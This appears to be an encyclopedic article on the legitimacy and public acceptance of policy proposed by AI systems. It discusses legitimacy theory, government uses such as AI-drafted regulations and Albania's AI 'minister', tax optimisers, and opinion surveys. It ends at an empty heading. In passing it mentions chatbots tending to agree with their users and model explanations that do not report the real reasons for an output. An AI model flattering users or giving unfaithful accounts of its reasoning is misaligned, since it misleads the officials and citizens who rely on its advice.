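# Legitimacy and public acceptance of policy proposed by AI systems

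## What is policy proposed by an AI, and what would make it legitimate?

An AI-proposed policy is a general rule, tax, plan or programme whose content an artificial-intelligence system substantially generated or selected, whoever formally adopts it. A congestion charge counts if a model generated its zones and rates, even if a city council voted for it. A ruling on one person's benefit claim does not count, because it applies an existing rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (2010) describes political legitimacy as a virtue of political institutions and of the decisions about laws, policies and candidates made within them. The term has a descriptive sense, which concerns what people believe about their rulers, and a normative sense, which concerns whether those rulers are entitled to rule. Writers on AI in government use both.

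In an invented example, a government asks an AI system how to cut greenhouse-gas emissions. The system recommends a carbon price of $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, with all the revenue returned to residents in equal shares. If emissions average 8 tonnes per resident, each resident receives $800. Someone whose consumption causes 5 tonnes of emissions pays $500 and gains $300 overall, while someone who causes 12 tonnes pays $1,200 and loses $400. The recommendation rests on several hundred pages of modelling that hardly any resident will read.

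### What the AI does, and what the officials do

An AI system can have four roles in making such a policy: informing, drafting, recommending and deciding. A system that informs supplies facts or forecasts, such as an estimate of how emissions differ between income groups, and people choose the policy. A system that drafts writes the bill after people have settled on a carbon price with a dividend. The draft still settles substantive questions, such as whether the charge covers air travel, whether children receive a full share, and whether someone who arrived in June counts as a resident. A system that recommends selects among policies, for instance by ranking the $100 charge above a subsidy for heat pumps or a ban on petrol cars. A system that decides produces output that takes effect without further human action, for instance by resetting the charge every quarter.

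Decision-making is hybrid when an AI proposes a policy and humans approve, amend or reject it. A policy is not AI-proposed if the AI only supplied information, though the distinction is less clear when that information rules out all options but one.

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean governance in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do. He describes the human's position using a scale from the debate on military drones. A human is in the loop if the system acts only on a human command, on the loop if the system acts by itself but a human can override it, and out of the loop if no human can override it. He observes that the humans in an algocracy may scrutinise the algorithm's recommendations or merely implement them, a difference that an organisation chart would not show.

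An AI system's recommendation can determine policy even when a minister has to approve it. If the minister signs whatever the system recommends, changing the recommended charge from $100 to $60 changes the law, but replacing the minister with another who does the same does not. The minister still has the legal power to set the charge, but control over the amount has passed to the system and to whoever built and instructed it. This can happen without anyone planning it. An official with forty files to clear by Friday cannot rerun the model, and rejecting its recommendation means finding an alternative that no one has prepared. Danaher adds that if a system relies on factors too complex for humans to understand, even a diligent human reviewer may be badly placed to second-guess it.

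His argument is conceptual and does not establish how often officials behave like this. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, is less worried, at least about models that invent facts. He thinks full automation of rule-making is unlikely and expects human supervisors to spot such errors when they check. That safeguard depends on how well they check. One possible measure is how often approvers amend or refuse a recommendation, but a low rate is ambiguous because consistently good recommendations would also produce it.

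### Acceptance, belief and entitlement

Suppose the carbon price becomes law. Acceptance is people's willingness to go along with it in what they say or do, for example by paying it, not rioting, and voting for parties that would keep it. Perceived legitimacy is their belief that the decision was rightfully made, which surveys can measure. Normative legitimacy is whether the decision was in fact rightfully made, regardless of what anyone believes.

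In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) uses the normative sense of legitimacy when he asks for arguments that establish a moral duty to obey collective decisions, even against one's own preferences. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) deliberately uses the other sense, a widespread belief among those subject to power that its exercise is rightful. Two authors who seem to disagree about whether an AI system is "legitimate" may therefore only be using the word in different senses.

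Each of the three can occur without the others, as some invented cases show:

- *Acceptance alone.* A junta imposes the carbon charge at the petrol pump. Drivers regard the junta as usurpers, and they are right, but they pay because there is no other petrol.
- *Perceived legitimacy alone.* A ministry announces that a citizens' assembly approved the charge. No assembly ever met. Residents believe the story and think the charge rightfully made, and they dodge it anyway by filling up across the border.
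- *Normative legitimacy alone.* An elected parliament debates the charge in public, amends it to protect those it would hit hardest, and passes it. A false rumour that the AI's owner bought the votes convinces most of the country that the law is a fraud, and people refuse to pay.

The last case assumes that open debate and a fair vote are enough to make a law rightful, which some theories of authority dispute.

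Abiri uses social media as a real example of performance and perceived legitimacy diverging. The platforms widened access and made it much easier to speak and organise, but people came to question why a handful of firms should set the rules of speech. He concludes that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because people also blamed the platforms for plain harms, not only for lacking authorisation, and users can close their accounts, an option taxpayers don't have with the state.

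People's beliefs about whether a policy is legitimate still affect how they behave. Engel summarises research on why people follow rules when they expect no audit. The factor he puts first is how they feel the administration or the courts have treated them or someone close to them. If he is right, residents will judge an AI-proposed tax largely by how the office that collects it treats them, whatever the quality of the model that proposed it.

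### Input, throughput and output

Scharpf draws his two grounds of legitimacy from Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Input legitimacy corresponds to government *by* the people. Binding decisions should come from an authentic expression of citizens' preferences, and citizens have reason to comply because the law is in that sense their own. Output legitimacy corresponds to government *for* the people. Decisions should serve the common interest, above all by solving problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot, and climate change is an obvious candidate.

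Scharpf argues that a majority vote gives the outvoted a reason to obey only if the majority's preferences in some way take account of the minority's welfare. His idea of output includes effectiveness, but also the rights, independent courts and other checks that keep governing power from abuse. A carbon price that met its target by ruining a few mining towns could fail on output by this definition.

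Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a third kind, throughput legitimacy, which concerns what happens inside the "black box" of the political system, between the demands that enter and the policies that leave. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge it by how accountable policy-makers are and how transparent, inclusive and open the process is. They also argue that, while scholars often let good results excuse low participation or a popular mandate excuse poor results, good procedure cannot compensate for weak input or output, though bad procedure can cast doubt on both. If a charge left emissions unchanged, a government could not make up for that by publishing every line of the carbon model and holding a year of hearings.

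*Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer, 2022) concludes that algorithmic decisions challenge all three kinds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy depends largely on who framed the question. If voters elected a party that had promised to price carbon and return the money, the AI is choosing means to an end they endorsed. If a ministry asked the system what would be best for the country, the system has decided how to trade jobs against climate, which the electorate should have settled. Engel points out that private businesses developed all the frontier models, mostly in the United States and China, and that legislative power shifts further to private firms as such models shape more rules. He also sees a gain in input legitimacy, because language models make it far easier for voters to find out where each party stands on an issue and to organise others around it.

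Throughput legitimacy suffers from opacity, which Abiri attributes to complexity and secrecy. Laypeople, and often experts, struggle to understand statistical inference in very many dimensions, and firms may withhold the model, data or instructions as trade secrets. A legislature can order a firm to disclose these, but disclosure would not make the computation intelligible. Abiri would accept published principles on what a system is for, short written reasons in important cases, and a way for people to have decisions reviewed, in place of a detailed analysis of every output.

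Scholars disagree about how much opacity by itself damages legitimacy. Danaher treats it as a threat in its own right, because people cannot take part in a procedure they cannot understand. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to him, holds that opacity damages legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public. On that view, it matters what exactly residents lose by not understanding the carbon model. If they lose the means to challenge their bills, that is a specific wrong that could perhaps be repaired.

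The best argument for AI-proposed policy is that its output could be better. Engel expects governments to use richer data, simulate different interventions, and adjust a rule based on how its first version worked. In the example, a ministry could compare fifty designs for the dividend and pick the one that leaves the fewest poor households worse off. The drawbacks he lists are intrusion, since finer rules need more data about individuals, and a shift of discretion from the officials who apply general rules to the people who write detailed ones. He bases his optimism on what the technology could do with information, which is weaker evidence than a record of better laws would be.

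An experiment by Engel and two colleagues bears on whether good output could make up for missing input. Participants earned money by a tedious task and owed 30 per cent of it in tax, which went to one of ten organisations. They could pay to replace a random choice of recipient with a vote. The more individual influence a voting rule gave them, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid the tax. But most participants also believed, correctly, that others would favour recipients that they themselves found acceptable. The experimenters concluded that participants wanted a say largely so that the money would go where they wanted.

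Even if people would give up their say to an AI that reliably produced good results, I doubt that would tell us much about whether they would accept a carbon price it proposed.

The donors could guess the result of a vote before paying for one, but nobody can predict what a carbon price will have done by 2060. Someone who values having a say only as a means to good results has even more reason to keep it when the results can't be predicted.

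### Why citizens cannot check

Verifying a proposal means checking that its reasoning is sound, either by following the reasoning or by using an independent test. Four obstacles can hinder this, and they need different remedies.

In the most familiar case, experts can follow the reasoning and laypeople cannot. An economist can read the chapter on how fuel prices affect driving, find the weak assumption and publish a rebuttal. Citizens then depend on experts, as they do with bridges and vaccines, but the experts can at least catch one another's mistakes. Outside economists can't do this if the firm that owns the model doesn't let them see it.

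No human can follow the reasoning of some AI systems. Danaher separates interpretable systems, whose workings can be explained in human language, from those whose workings cannot. Engel places today's frontier models in the second group and says that effectively the only way to learn how one works is to experiment on it by varying the inputs and observing the outputs. He concedes that the human brain is no more transparent, but people have thousands of years' practice in dealing with other people's brains and very little in dealing with language models.

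The system's stated reasoning may also differ from its real reasoning. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. Suppose the system justifies $100 with a chain of damage estimates, but actually produced that figure because it was common in its training text. A reader could check every step of the justification without learning where the number came from. This hardly matters if the argument proves its conclusion, because a proof's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it or why. But it matters a great deal if the evidence supports anything from $50 to $200, because something other than the evidence must then have determined the choice of $100, and readers can't learn what it was from an unfaithful explanation.

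Finally, the results may come too late, or there may be nothing to compare them with. If emissions fall by 10 per cent after three years of the charge, they might have fallen by 6 per cent without it, and there is no identical country without the charge to compare. Schmidt and Wood remark that policy output can be indeterminate, especially in the short term. Voters may therefore have to judge a policy at an election before its effects are clear. This obstacle would remain even if every citizen could understand the model.

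### Taking the carbon dividend apart

The household arithmetic is open to anyone. With a price of *p* dollars a tonne, average emissions of *a* tonnes and personal emissions of *e* tonnes, a resident's net gain is *p* × (*a* − *e*). At $100 and 8 tonnes, the person emitting 5 gains $300 and the person emitting 12 loses $400, and across the whole population gains and losses cancel. The sum assumes that the charge covers all emissions and that administration costs nothing. It also assumes that the average stays at 8 tonnes, which it should not do if the policy works:

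| Personal emissions | Charge paid | Net result if the average is 8 tonnes (dividend $800) | Net result if the average falls to 7 tonnes (dividend $700) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tonnes | $500 | +$300 | +$200 |
| 8 tonnes | $800 | $0 | −$100 |
| 12 tonnes | $1,200 | −$400 | −$500 |

The dividend shrinks as the charge succeeds, and people who cannot change their habits fall further behind. How far the average will fall is a question for specialists, who can study how drivers and factories responded to past price changes. So is the question of who bears the cost, since a refinery that pays the charge may raise prices, lower wages or accept smaller profits.

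The average also doesn't determine how many people gain. If seven residents in ten emit 5 tonnes and three emit 15, the average is 8, and seven gain $300 while three lose $700. If three emit 1 tonne and seven emit 11, the average is still 8, but three gain $700 and seven lose $300. A citizen can't work out by hand which distribution matches the real country, though a statistician with good survey data can.

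It may be impossible to check the effects in 2060 in time to matter, because they depend on inventions not yet made and on what other governments do. Testing parts of a climate or economic model against the past is worthwhile, but it does not verify the whole forecast.

Other parts of the proposal are value judgements that more data would not settle. One is the choice of equal shares, since the government could have paid more to the poor, or to people in the countryside who have no bus. The larger one is how to weigh future people. Economists usually discount later costs at a yearly rate. In 2026, damage of $1,000 in 2060 counts as about $713 at a rate of 1 per cent and about $264 at 4 per cent. Part of the rate can reflect a forecast that people in 2060 will be richer and will miss the money less. Any part that counts them for less merely because they live later is an ethical choice, and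 changing it changes the recommended price even if the forecast damage stays the same.

An AI system may choose which moral theory to apply without anyone asking it to. Engel reports that he and two colleagues gave four language models dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. When the sacrifice meant pulling a lever to divert a trolley, all four intervened more often than human participants did. When it meant pushing someone off a bridge or letting one patient die to save five, three of the models mostly intervened, but Claude mostly did not. When the models were then told which moral theory to apply, Gemini adapted readily, Mistral adapted to some extent, Llama barely changed, and Claude was hard to persuade to decide on utilitarian grounds.

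The tests show that models can differ in their moral leanings, that experiments can expose these leanings, and that instructions do not always remove them. However, trolley problems are very different from tax policy, and newer models may lean differently. A parliament that wants to choose its own discount rate would have to ask the model for the carbon price under several rates and check that the price changes as it should.

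## How far do AI systems already shape public policy?

In most documented government uses, AI helps inform or draft policy. Officials and legislators use it to sort submissions, look for mistakes and produce first drafts. A few governments want AI to help choose which rules to keep, and Albania has given a chatbot the title of minister. Much of what is known about these projects comes from the politicians who launched them, and their announcements often describe what a system will do in the future.

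### Sorting submissions and finding errors

In 2025 British officials used Consult, a tool the government had built for itself, to sort submissions on reforming the water industry. According to government figures cited in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Consult grouped more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours, at a cost of £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

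If 22 hours is the total working time, the experts had about 1.6 seconds per response. Nobody could reread the responses that fast, so they presumably checked a sample or the list of themes. A sample will show whether the tool handles common arguments properly, but it can easily miss a rare one. Suppose that 20 of the 50,000 responses point out the same overlooked danger, and the tool files them under "general concerns". A random sample of 500 responses would have about an 80% chance of missing all 20.

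Consult sorts the responses and ministers still choose the policy, but an argument lost in the sorting can't influence them. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which researches Parliament, told Stokel-Walker that people still have to check whether the themes are accurate, and that officials need rules on what they will disclose about their use of AI. Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin worries more about the submissions. British residents can already use an AI tool to object to planning applications, and anyone who can generate thousands of plausible objections can make a consultation useless as a record of public opinion.

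Legislatures have similar tools. The Italian Senate uses AI to group overlapping amendments so that staff can compare them faster and spot attempts at filibustering. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies classifies legislative material with a system called Ulysses, and New Zealand's drafting office has tested using AI to write first drafts of the notes that explain each clause of a bill.

In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that flagged a mistake in gambling-tax legislation. The mistake let online casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. Prime Minister Kristen Michal responded by encouraging parliament to consider checking bills with AI. The tool found a discrepancy between what legislators had meant to tax and what they had written, but it did not propose policy, and a lawyer could confirm the mistake by reading the clause once it was identified. This makes the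 case one of the least troubling uses of AI in law-making, and it is also one of the few with a concrete benefit.

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often consulted ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion, for instance on what others had done or whether the government should be thinking the exact opposite. Euronews' *Primeiro-ministro sueco usa IA para tomar decisões no governo* (2025) reports his assurance that this did not replace political decisions. It also quotes Virginia Dignum, a specialist in responsible AI at Umeå University, who objected that Swedes had not voted for rule by ChatGPT and that relying on it for simple things breeds overconfidence. People outside his office cannot tell whether a chatbot's answer ever changed his mind.

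The Swedish government later restricted chatbots for data security reasons. According to Jauns.lv's *Zviedrijas valdība aizliedz izmantot "ChatGPT" un "Claude"*, government staff could no longer use the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude on their work computers from 26 October 2026. They could still use Microsoft's Copilot, and Cybernews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude, citing security risks* adds that some staff kept access to the other two through a platform the authorities had built. The rule protects confidential documents but doesn't limit how far officials may rely on an AI's advice.

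### Legislators who draft with chatbots

Sandle (2026), in *AI arrives in Parliament*, wrote in October of Sweden's "chatbot lawmakers". No chatbot has a seat in the Swedish parliament, but human members do appear to be filing text that chatbots helped to write. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and Edinburgh Napier University ran detection software over 13,565 Swedish parliamentary motions and 4,209 British parliamentary statements from 2021 to April 2026. Mediafax's *Politicienii folosesc inteligența artificială pentru discursuri și legi fără să spună alegătorilor* summarises the findings:

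| | Earlier share with at least one flagged paragraph | Latest share with at least one flagged paragraph | Latest share flagged as a whole document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish motions | 1.7% (2022–23) | 9.4% (2025–26) | 6.5% |
| British statements | about 3.5% (2022) | about 15% (2026) | 2.1% |

The Swedish figure of 9.4 per cent amounts to about 300 motions. The researchers found no acknowledgement of AI in any of the texts they flagged.

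Such detection software cannot show who used a chatbot or for what. When the researchers tried theirs on documents from 2021, before chatbots were widely available, it wrongly flagged only one document in each country. The British figure for 2022 is harder to explain, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year. Some of those flags were probably false, and some of the later ones may be too, but the rise since then is too large to dismiss.

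Jan Riise, the Swedish Greens' spokesperson on AI, said that the results did not surprise him and that politicians should disclose their use of AI. He distinguished between using a chatbot for research and asking it to write a whole proposal. Detection software can't make that distinction, because a member who dictated every idea and asked for better prose might produce the same text as one who typed "write me a motion about railways".

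Canada had a similar argument in September 2026, after *The Economist* reported that AI-detection software had flagged up to 20 per cent of what members said in the House of Commons in late 2025. In CityNews' *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026), the Conservative Luc Berthold says he uses AI for research and will probably keep a sentence if it is really good. The Liberal Ben Carr thinks generating an entire speech would be "somewhat problematic" but doesn't object to using AI to collect one's thoughts. A speech doesn't change the law, so the figure is better evidence of members' habits than of AI's influence on policy.

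The best-documented case of AI influencing a bill is a small one. For *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, McQue interviewed Monique Priestley, a Democratic member of Vermont's House of Representatives. Priestley had asked a language model how other states protect the personal data they hold, and its answers drew her attention to a Californian law. She contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, about the law and then introduced a similar bill. Besides supplying information, the model had brought one option to her attention rather than another. Priestley says that she has another person check what she develops with AI and doesn't know how many of her colleagues do the same.

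### The US Department of Transportation

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed its staff how Gemini, Google's language model, could write federal regulations. The investigative newsroom ProPublica revealed the department's plan to use AI for this in January 2026, drawing on department records and interviews with six staff members. Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026) carries the same report.

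Drafting and revising a complex federal rule can take months or years. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, with Gemini's part taking no more than 20 minutes. According to meeting notes, he told colleagues that the department did not even need a very good rule, only one that was "good enough".

The drafts in the demonstration often lacked legally required wording, according to *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026). Wilkins reports in *Trump Department Responsible for Airline Safety Using AI to Write New Regulations* that Mike Horton, the department's former chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules.

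Officials would still choose the subject of a rule and decide whether to issue it, but how much else they would do is disputed. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) notes that the department's leaders expected AI to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that staff feared becoming proofreaders. His conclusion that the language model would be doing the deciding goes further than the evidence, since a person would still choose to regulate, say, gas pipeline inspections. But the model's draft would set details such as how often inspectors visit, and a proofreader with a 30-day deadline is unlikely to reconsider them.

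The plan also covers the reasons for a rule. American agencies must publish a detailed justification and respond to public comments. The presenter at the demonstration reportedly dismissed most of the introductory text in the department's rules as "word salad" that Gemini could easily produce. If officials settle on a rule first and a model then writes the justification, the published reasons are not a faithful explanation of the decision. Human drafters have also written justifications for rules officials had already chosen, but they could ask the officials for their reasons.

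ProPublica's documents show that the department had the plan. The evidence that it used AI on a real rule is weaker and comes from one staff member, who said the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. It is unclear whether the department has since issued any rule written by Gemini. Ascher advises lawyers and campaigners to search the department's new rules for errors, which could lead a court to strike the rules down, and to press the department to disclose where it used AI.

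### Choosing which rules to repeal

Software that selects rules for repeal is recommending policy, because repealing a limit on a pollutant changes policy as much as adopting it did. In the summer of 2025, reporters learned that the US DOGE Service, an office President Trump set up to shrink the federal government, hoped to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations within months. In February 2026, Ascher described the service as a former office. It isn't clear how many rules, if any, agencies repealed because an AI system picked them.

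In July 2025 Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a company founded that year, aiming to cut regulation by a third. McQue describes a system that scans regulations and guidance documents for material that agencies could streamline. The company says its product can also draft new rules and supply citations for them. Youngkin left office in January 2026, and no independent figures show how much his agencies cut or how often they rejected what the software flagged.

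In both plans, people set the target and the software helped choose what to cut. A target makes the software's suggestions harder to refuse. Suppose an agency must cut 300 of its 900 rules, and the software flags exactly 300. An official who wants to keep one of those rules has to find another to cut that the software didn't flag. If the software flagged 500, the agency would have more choice, because the official could review the list and keep that rule without looking for a replacement outside it.

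In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a more ambitious project, a Regulatory Intelligence Office whose AI system is meant to link federal and local laws with court rulings and public services, track the effects of laws day to day, and suggest amendments. The government forecast that this could make law-making up to 70 per cent faster. If the system worked as described, it would recommend changes continually. The officials who received its suggestions would not answer to voters as Virginia's governor does, because the country's rulers are not popularly elected.

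### Albania's AI minister

Albania's Diella has the most senior title of any of these systems. It started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Prime Minister Edi Rama announced on 11 September that Diella would become minister for public procurement and assess every bid for a government contract, making tenders "100% free of corruption". Parliament approved Rama's cabinet a week later, after members watched a prerecorded video of Diella's avatar.

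A year on, it was still unclear what, if anything, Diella did in tenders. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) relays findings by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network. The head of Albania's procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development, and the agency had only just finished writing the technical specifications. The "minister" has no staff, building or budget, and the government has never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The opposition Democratic Party has taken the question of responsibility to the Constitutional Court.

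Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The agency's director is under house arrest. According to ABC Color, nothing so far suggests that anyone used Diella itself in the alleged scheme. The case is still awkward for Rama's argument that software has no friends to favour, because the people who write its specifications and maintain it could favour their own friends. An honest procurement system needs honest people in those jobs as well.

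Rama was still defending Diella at the United Nations in September 2026, as a way to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports. He has also announced a second system, Gjoni, for part of the procurement process. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he said that losing bidders would be able to go through every page of a tender by hand, and that he hoped this would eventually persuade them they had deserved to lose. Allowing this manual review is a sensible concession to people who can't verify what the software does, if the government keeps the promise.

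Even a fully working Diella would not make policy in the sense used here, because it would apply existing rules to particular bids. A less publicized Albanian project may come closer to making policy. According to the Bulgarian report *Албания подготвя национална програма за изкуствен интелект*, Rama has said that the government is testing AI in its legal departments and plans to extend it throughout the administration.

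### How a system arrives at a proposal

Nearly all the text-writing systems described so far are language models. A language model is trained on an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of a text, then trained further to follow instructions. When an official asks for a rule on pipeline inspections, the model writes it piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the request, any documents supplied and what it has already written. Products like Vulcan's also give the model access to statutes and court decisions. A draft can therefore look like a competent regulation even if nobody has calculated its effects. Current models can calculate them if they have the data and software, but a 20-minute draft need not include such calculations.

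Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that models trained on existing laws may steer legislators towards what earlier legislatures did. Priestley's bill fits this pattern, though legislators borrowed from California long before chatbots existed. The wording of a request also affects the answer. Priestley observes that legislators usually want support for something they have already decided to pass, and that chatbots tend to agree with their users.

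A small project in RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) used prompts alone to make a language model improve on its first policy draft. The model drafted a strategy for reducing violent crime, then played "virtual stakeholders" who criticised the draft from different positions and suggested changes. It kept the changes that improved overall satisfaction, wrote a new version and repeated the process. The result was more detailed and closer to the research evidence than the strategy the model produced when simply asked for one. RAND recommends such drafts only as a starting point for human discussion. The virtual stakeholders are based on the model's predictions of what people want, so if those predictions are wrong about a group, that group will be misrepresented in every round.

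An optimiser works from a simulated world and a score rather than from written arguments. The best-known example in tax policy is the AI Economist, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2022. Simulated workers with different skills gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for income, learning by trial and error how much to work. A simulated government sets the tax rate for each income bracket and shares out the revenue equally. It also learns by trial and error, adjusting the rates to raise its score while the workers adapt to them.

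In one version, the score is equality multiplied by productivity, which is the workers' total income. Equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. In an invented example, a low tax gives a total income of 1,000 and an equality of 0.5, while a higher tax gives 800 and 0.7. The scores are 500 and 560, so the optimiser selects the higher tax. If the score were total income alone, it would select the lower one. The simulation is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the score its designers chose.

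In very simple simulated economies, the AI Economist found the tax that economic theory already identified as optimal. In more complicated ones, it scored better than the standard formulas it was compared with, even though some workers learned to reduce their tax by shifting income between periods. But these economies had only a handful of workers and no banks, foreign trade or elections. Later projects tried to make the simulation more realistic. TaxAI (2023) expanded it to thousands of households, and the LLM Economist (2025) used language models as both the taxpayers and the planner, with incomes based on American census data. A tax schedule that performs best in these simulations would still have to be tested in a real economy.

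The optimiser's reasons are harder to understand than a language model's because it produces a list of rates without an argument. But its goal is written as a formula that a parliament could debate and change, whereas a language model asked for "the best tax reform" may leave its goal unstated.

### Large reforms

No government in the deployments described here openly adopted a large economic or environmental reform because an AI recommended it. Virginia's order was open and covered the whole state government, but the goal of cutting a third of the rules came from the governor. The Department of Transportation's plan could produce binding national rules, but the department did not announce it to the public. The AI Economist recommended tax schedules only to a simulated government.

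A reform proposed by an AI system could already exist without the public knowing. If hundreds of Swedish motions contain undisclosed AI-written passages, a finance ministry could also have taken the core of a tax plan from a chatbot without saying so. Citizens would then have accepted or rejected the plan without knowing where it came from, so their reaction would not be evidence of whether they accept AI-proposed policy.

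## Do people want AI to have a say in political decisions?

In surveys, many people want AI to help with political decisions, but few want it to make them. Far more people think an AI would decide well than want it to decide.

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on AI for laboratories and governments, runs an international online survey called the Global Dialogues. Round 9, in 2026, had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, and 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But when the project asked how they would most like community decisions handled, only 3.7 per cent chose an AI deciding for them, while 49.7 per cent chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Even when asked to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8 per cent said that it should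 never decide the rules everyone lives under.

At most about a tenth of the people who thought AI would make better decisions than their representatives chose to let it decide. The rest wanted something else. These answers are consistent because the "better decisions" question is about competence, while the other two are about who should have the power.

Participants also voted on possible reasons for leaving the decision to humans. In every demographic group, at least 45 per cent agreed that humans should decide because they are affected by the decision and the AI is not. Making the AI more accurate would not address this objection.

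These percentages describe the participants and may not reflect public opinion in any country. The project recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 67 per cent were under 35. They were also more urban and more at ease online than most people. The project acknowledges that its sample is not nationally representative. Estimating what share of a country holds a view requires a probability sample, in which every adult has a known chance of selection.

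### The 58 per cent figure

The Collective Intelligence Project has reported that 37 or 38 per cent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* gives 38 per cent for the sixth round, in August 2025, and adds that the result had held steady in every round. *How the World Lives with AI*, the project's summary of seven rounds, gives 37 per cent, as does Zarinah Agnew, its research director. The project's review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, gives 58 per cent, which is almost certainly a mistake, given the figures in its other publications.

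The 58 per cent probably comes from a different question, which the project asked in its fourth round in May 2025, about whether people trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, 58 per cent did, while 28 per cent trusted elected officials and 38 per cent agreed with the "better decisions" statement. Other publications give different figures for trust in chatbots. Agnew gives 56.6 per cent, and a Collective Intelligence Project post about what appears to be the same round gives 50 per cent.

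*How the World Lives with AI* also treats the 58 per cent as the share who trust chatbots *more than* elected representatives, which doesn't follow. If everyone who trusted officials also trusted their chatbot, only 30 per cent would trust the chatbot but not the officials. The other 28 per cent would trust both, and might trust either one more.

*A global snapshot of trust and AI* says "the global public" consistently reported that AI could make better decisions, though little more than a third of participants had agreed. It also says agreement rose slightly with each round between March and August 2025. The Round 9 figure of 36.6 per cent suggests that the rise didn't last or was only chance. Each round had about 1,000 participants, too few to distinguish a change of one or two percentage points from chance.

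In January 2019, IE University in Spain surveyed 2,500 adults in seven European countries. The university's own report said a quarter were "somewhat or totally in favor" of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported that a quarter would prefer AI to make policy decisions instead of politicians, but someone can be somewhat in favour of letting an AI make such decisions without preferring it to politicians.

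### Better than whom?

People who agree that AI could make better decisions than their representatives may be expressing admiration for AI or contempt for the representatives. In the sixth round of Global Dialogues, participants trusted family doctors most and AI chatbots second, with elected representatives and civil servants near the bottom. Global Dialogues suggests that people may be responding to what they find reliable and responsive, not necessarily giving machines moral authority.

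The question about community decisions offered a more attractive alternative to AI, deciding for oneself, and few people wanted to give that up. Only 3.7 per cent chose an AI to decide for them, and 8.4 per cent chose a human, which is roughly what an elected representative does. Of the 12 per cent or so who wanted to hand over the decision, three in ten chose the AI. That is not far below the 37 per cent who thought that AI could decide better than their representatives, though it rests on only about 40 people. The 3.7 per cent figure shows how few people want an AI to decide when they could decide themselves, but not how many would choose an AI over a minister. The choice between an AI and a minister is more realistic for a national carbon price, which residents cannot each set for themselves.

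DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *Ad Machina*, tested whether Americans' support for AI depends on who would otherwise decide. In the summer of 2024, they asked about 2,500 people whether they would support AI setting the base interest rate of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. President Trump, a Republican, had appointed the bank's chair, Jerome Powell, and President Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully attribute his appointment to either president. Support for AI was higher among people who were told that the other party's president had appointed Powell.

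The researchers estimate that coming to see Powell as a member of the other party increases support for AI by over 45 per cent. This estimate covers only "compliers", the people whose view of Powell the message actually changed. Respondents who ignored the message or had already made up their minds dilute the difference between the groups. Suppose the message changes the view of one respondent in five and raises support across the whole group by 4 percentage points. If it affects nobody else's support, the effect among compliers is 4 divided by 0.2, or 20 points. The 45 per cent is therefore neither the increase across the whole sample nor the share of Americans who want an AI to set interest rates.

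Support of this kind could be short-lived. If people favour AI because their opponents are in power, a change of government should make it less attractive to the winners and more attractive to the losers. Someone also has to choose and instruct the AI, and if that were a president from the other party, people might soon stop seeing it as neutral.

*Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) seems to conflict with this. It found that the more people trusted their government, the more willing they were to let AI carry out administrative work. The data came from online panels in November 2024, with complete answers from 987 people in Britain and 2,157 in Japan.

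The two results are compatible because the AI has a different role in each. In the American experiment, it would take a decision away from an official whom some respondents saw as an opponent. In the British and Japanese survey, it would work for the government. Someone who distrusts ministers might prefer an AI to them but still fear an AI under their control. A finance ministry adopting a carbon price it had obtained from an AI system would be closer to the second situation, so distrust of politicians could reduce support for the policy.

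### Advising and deciding

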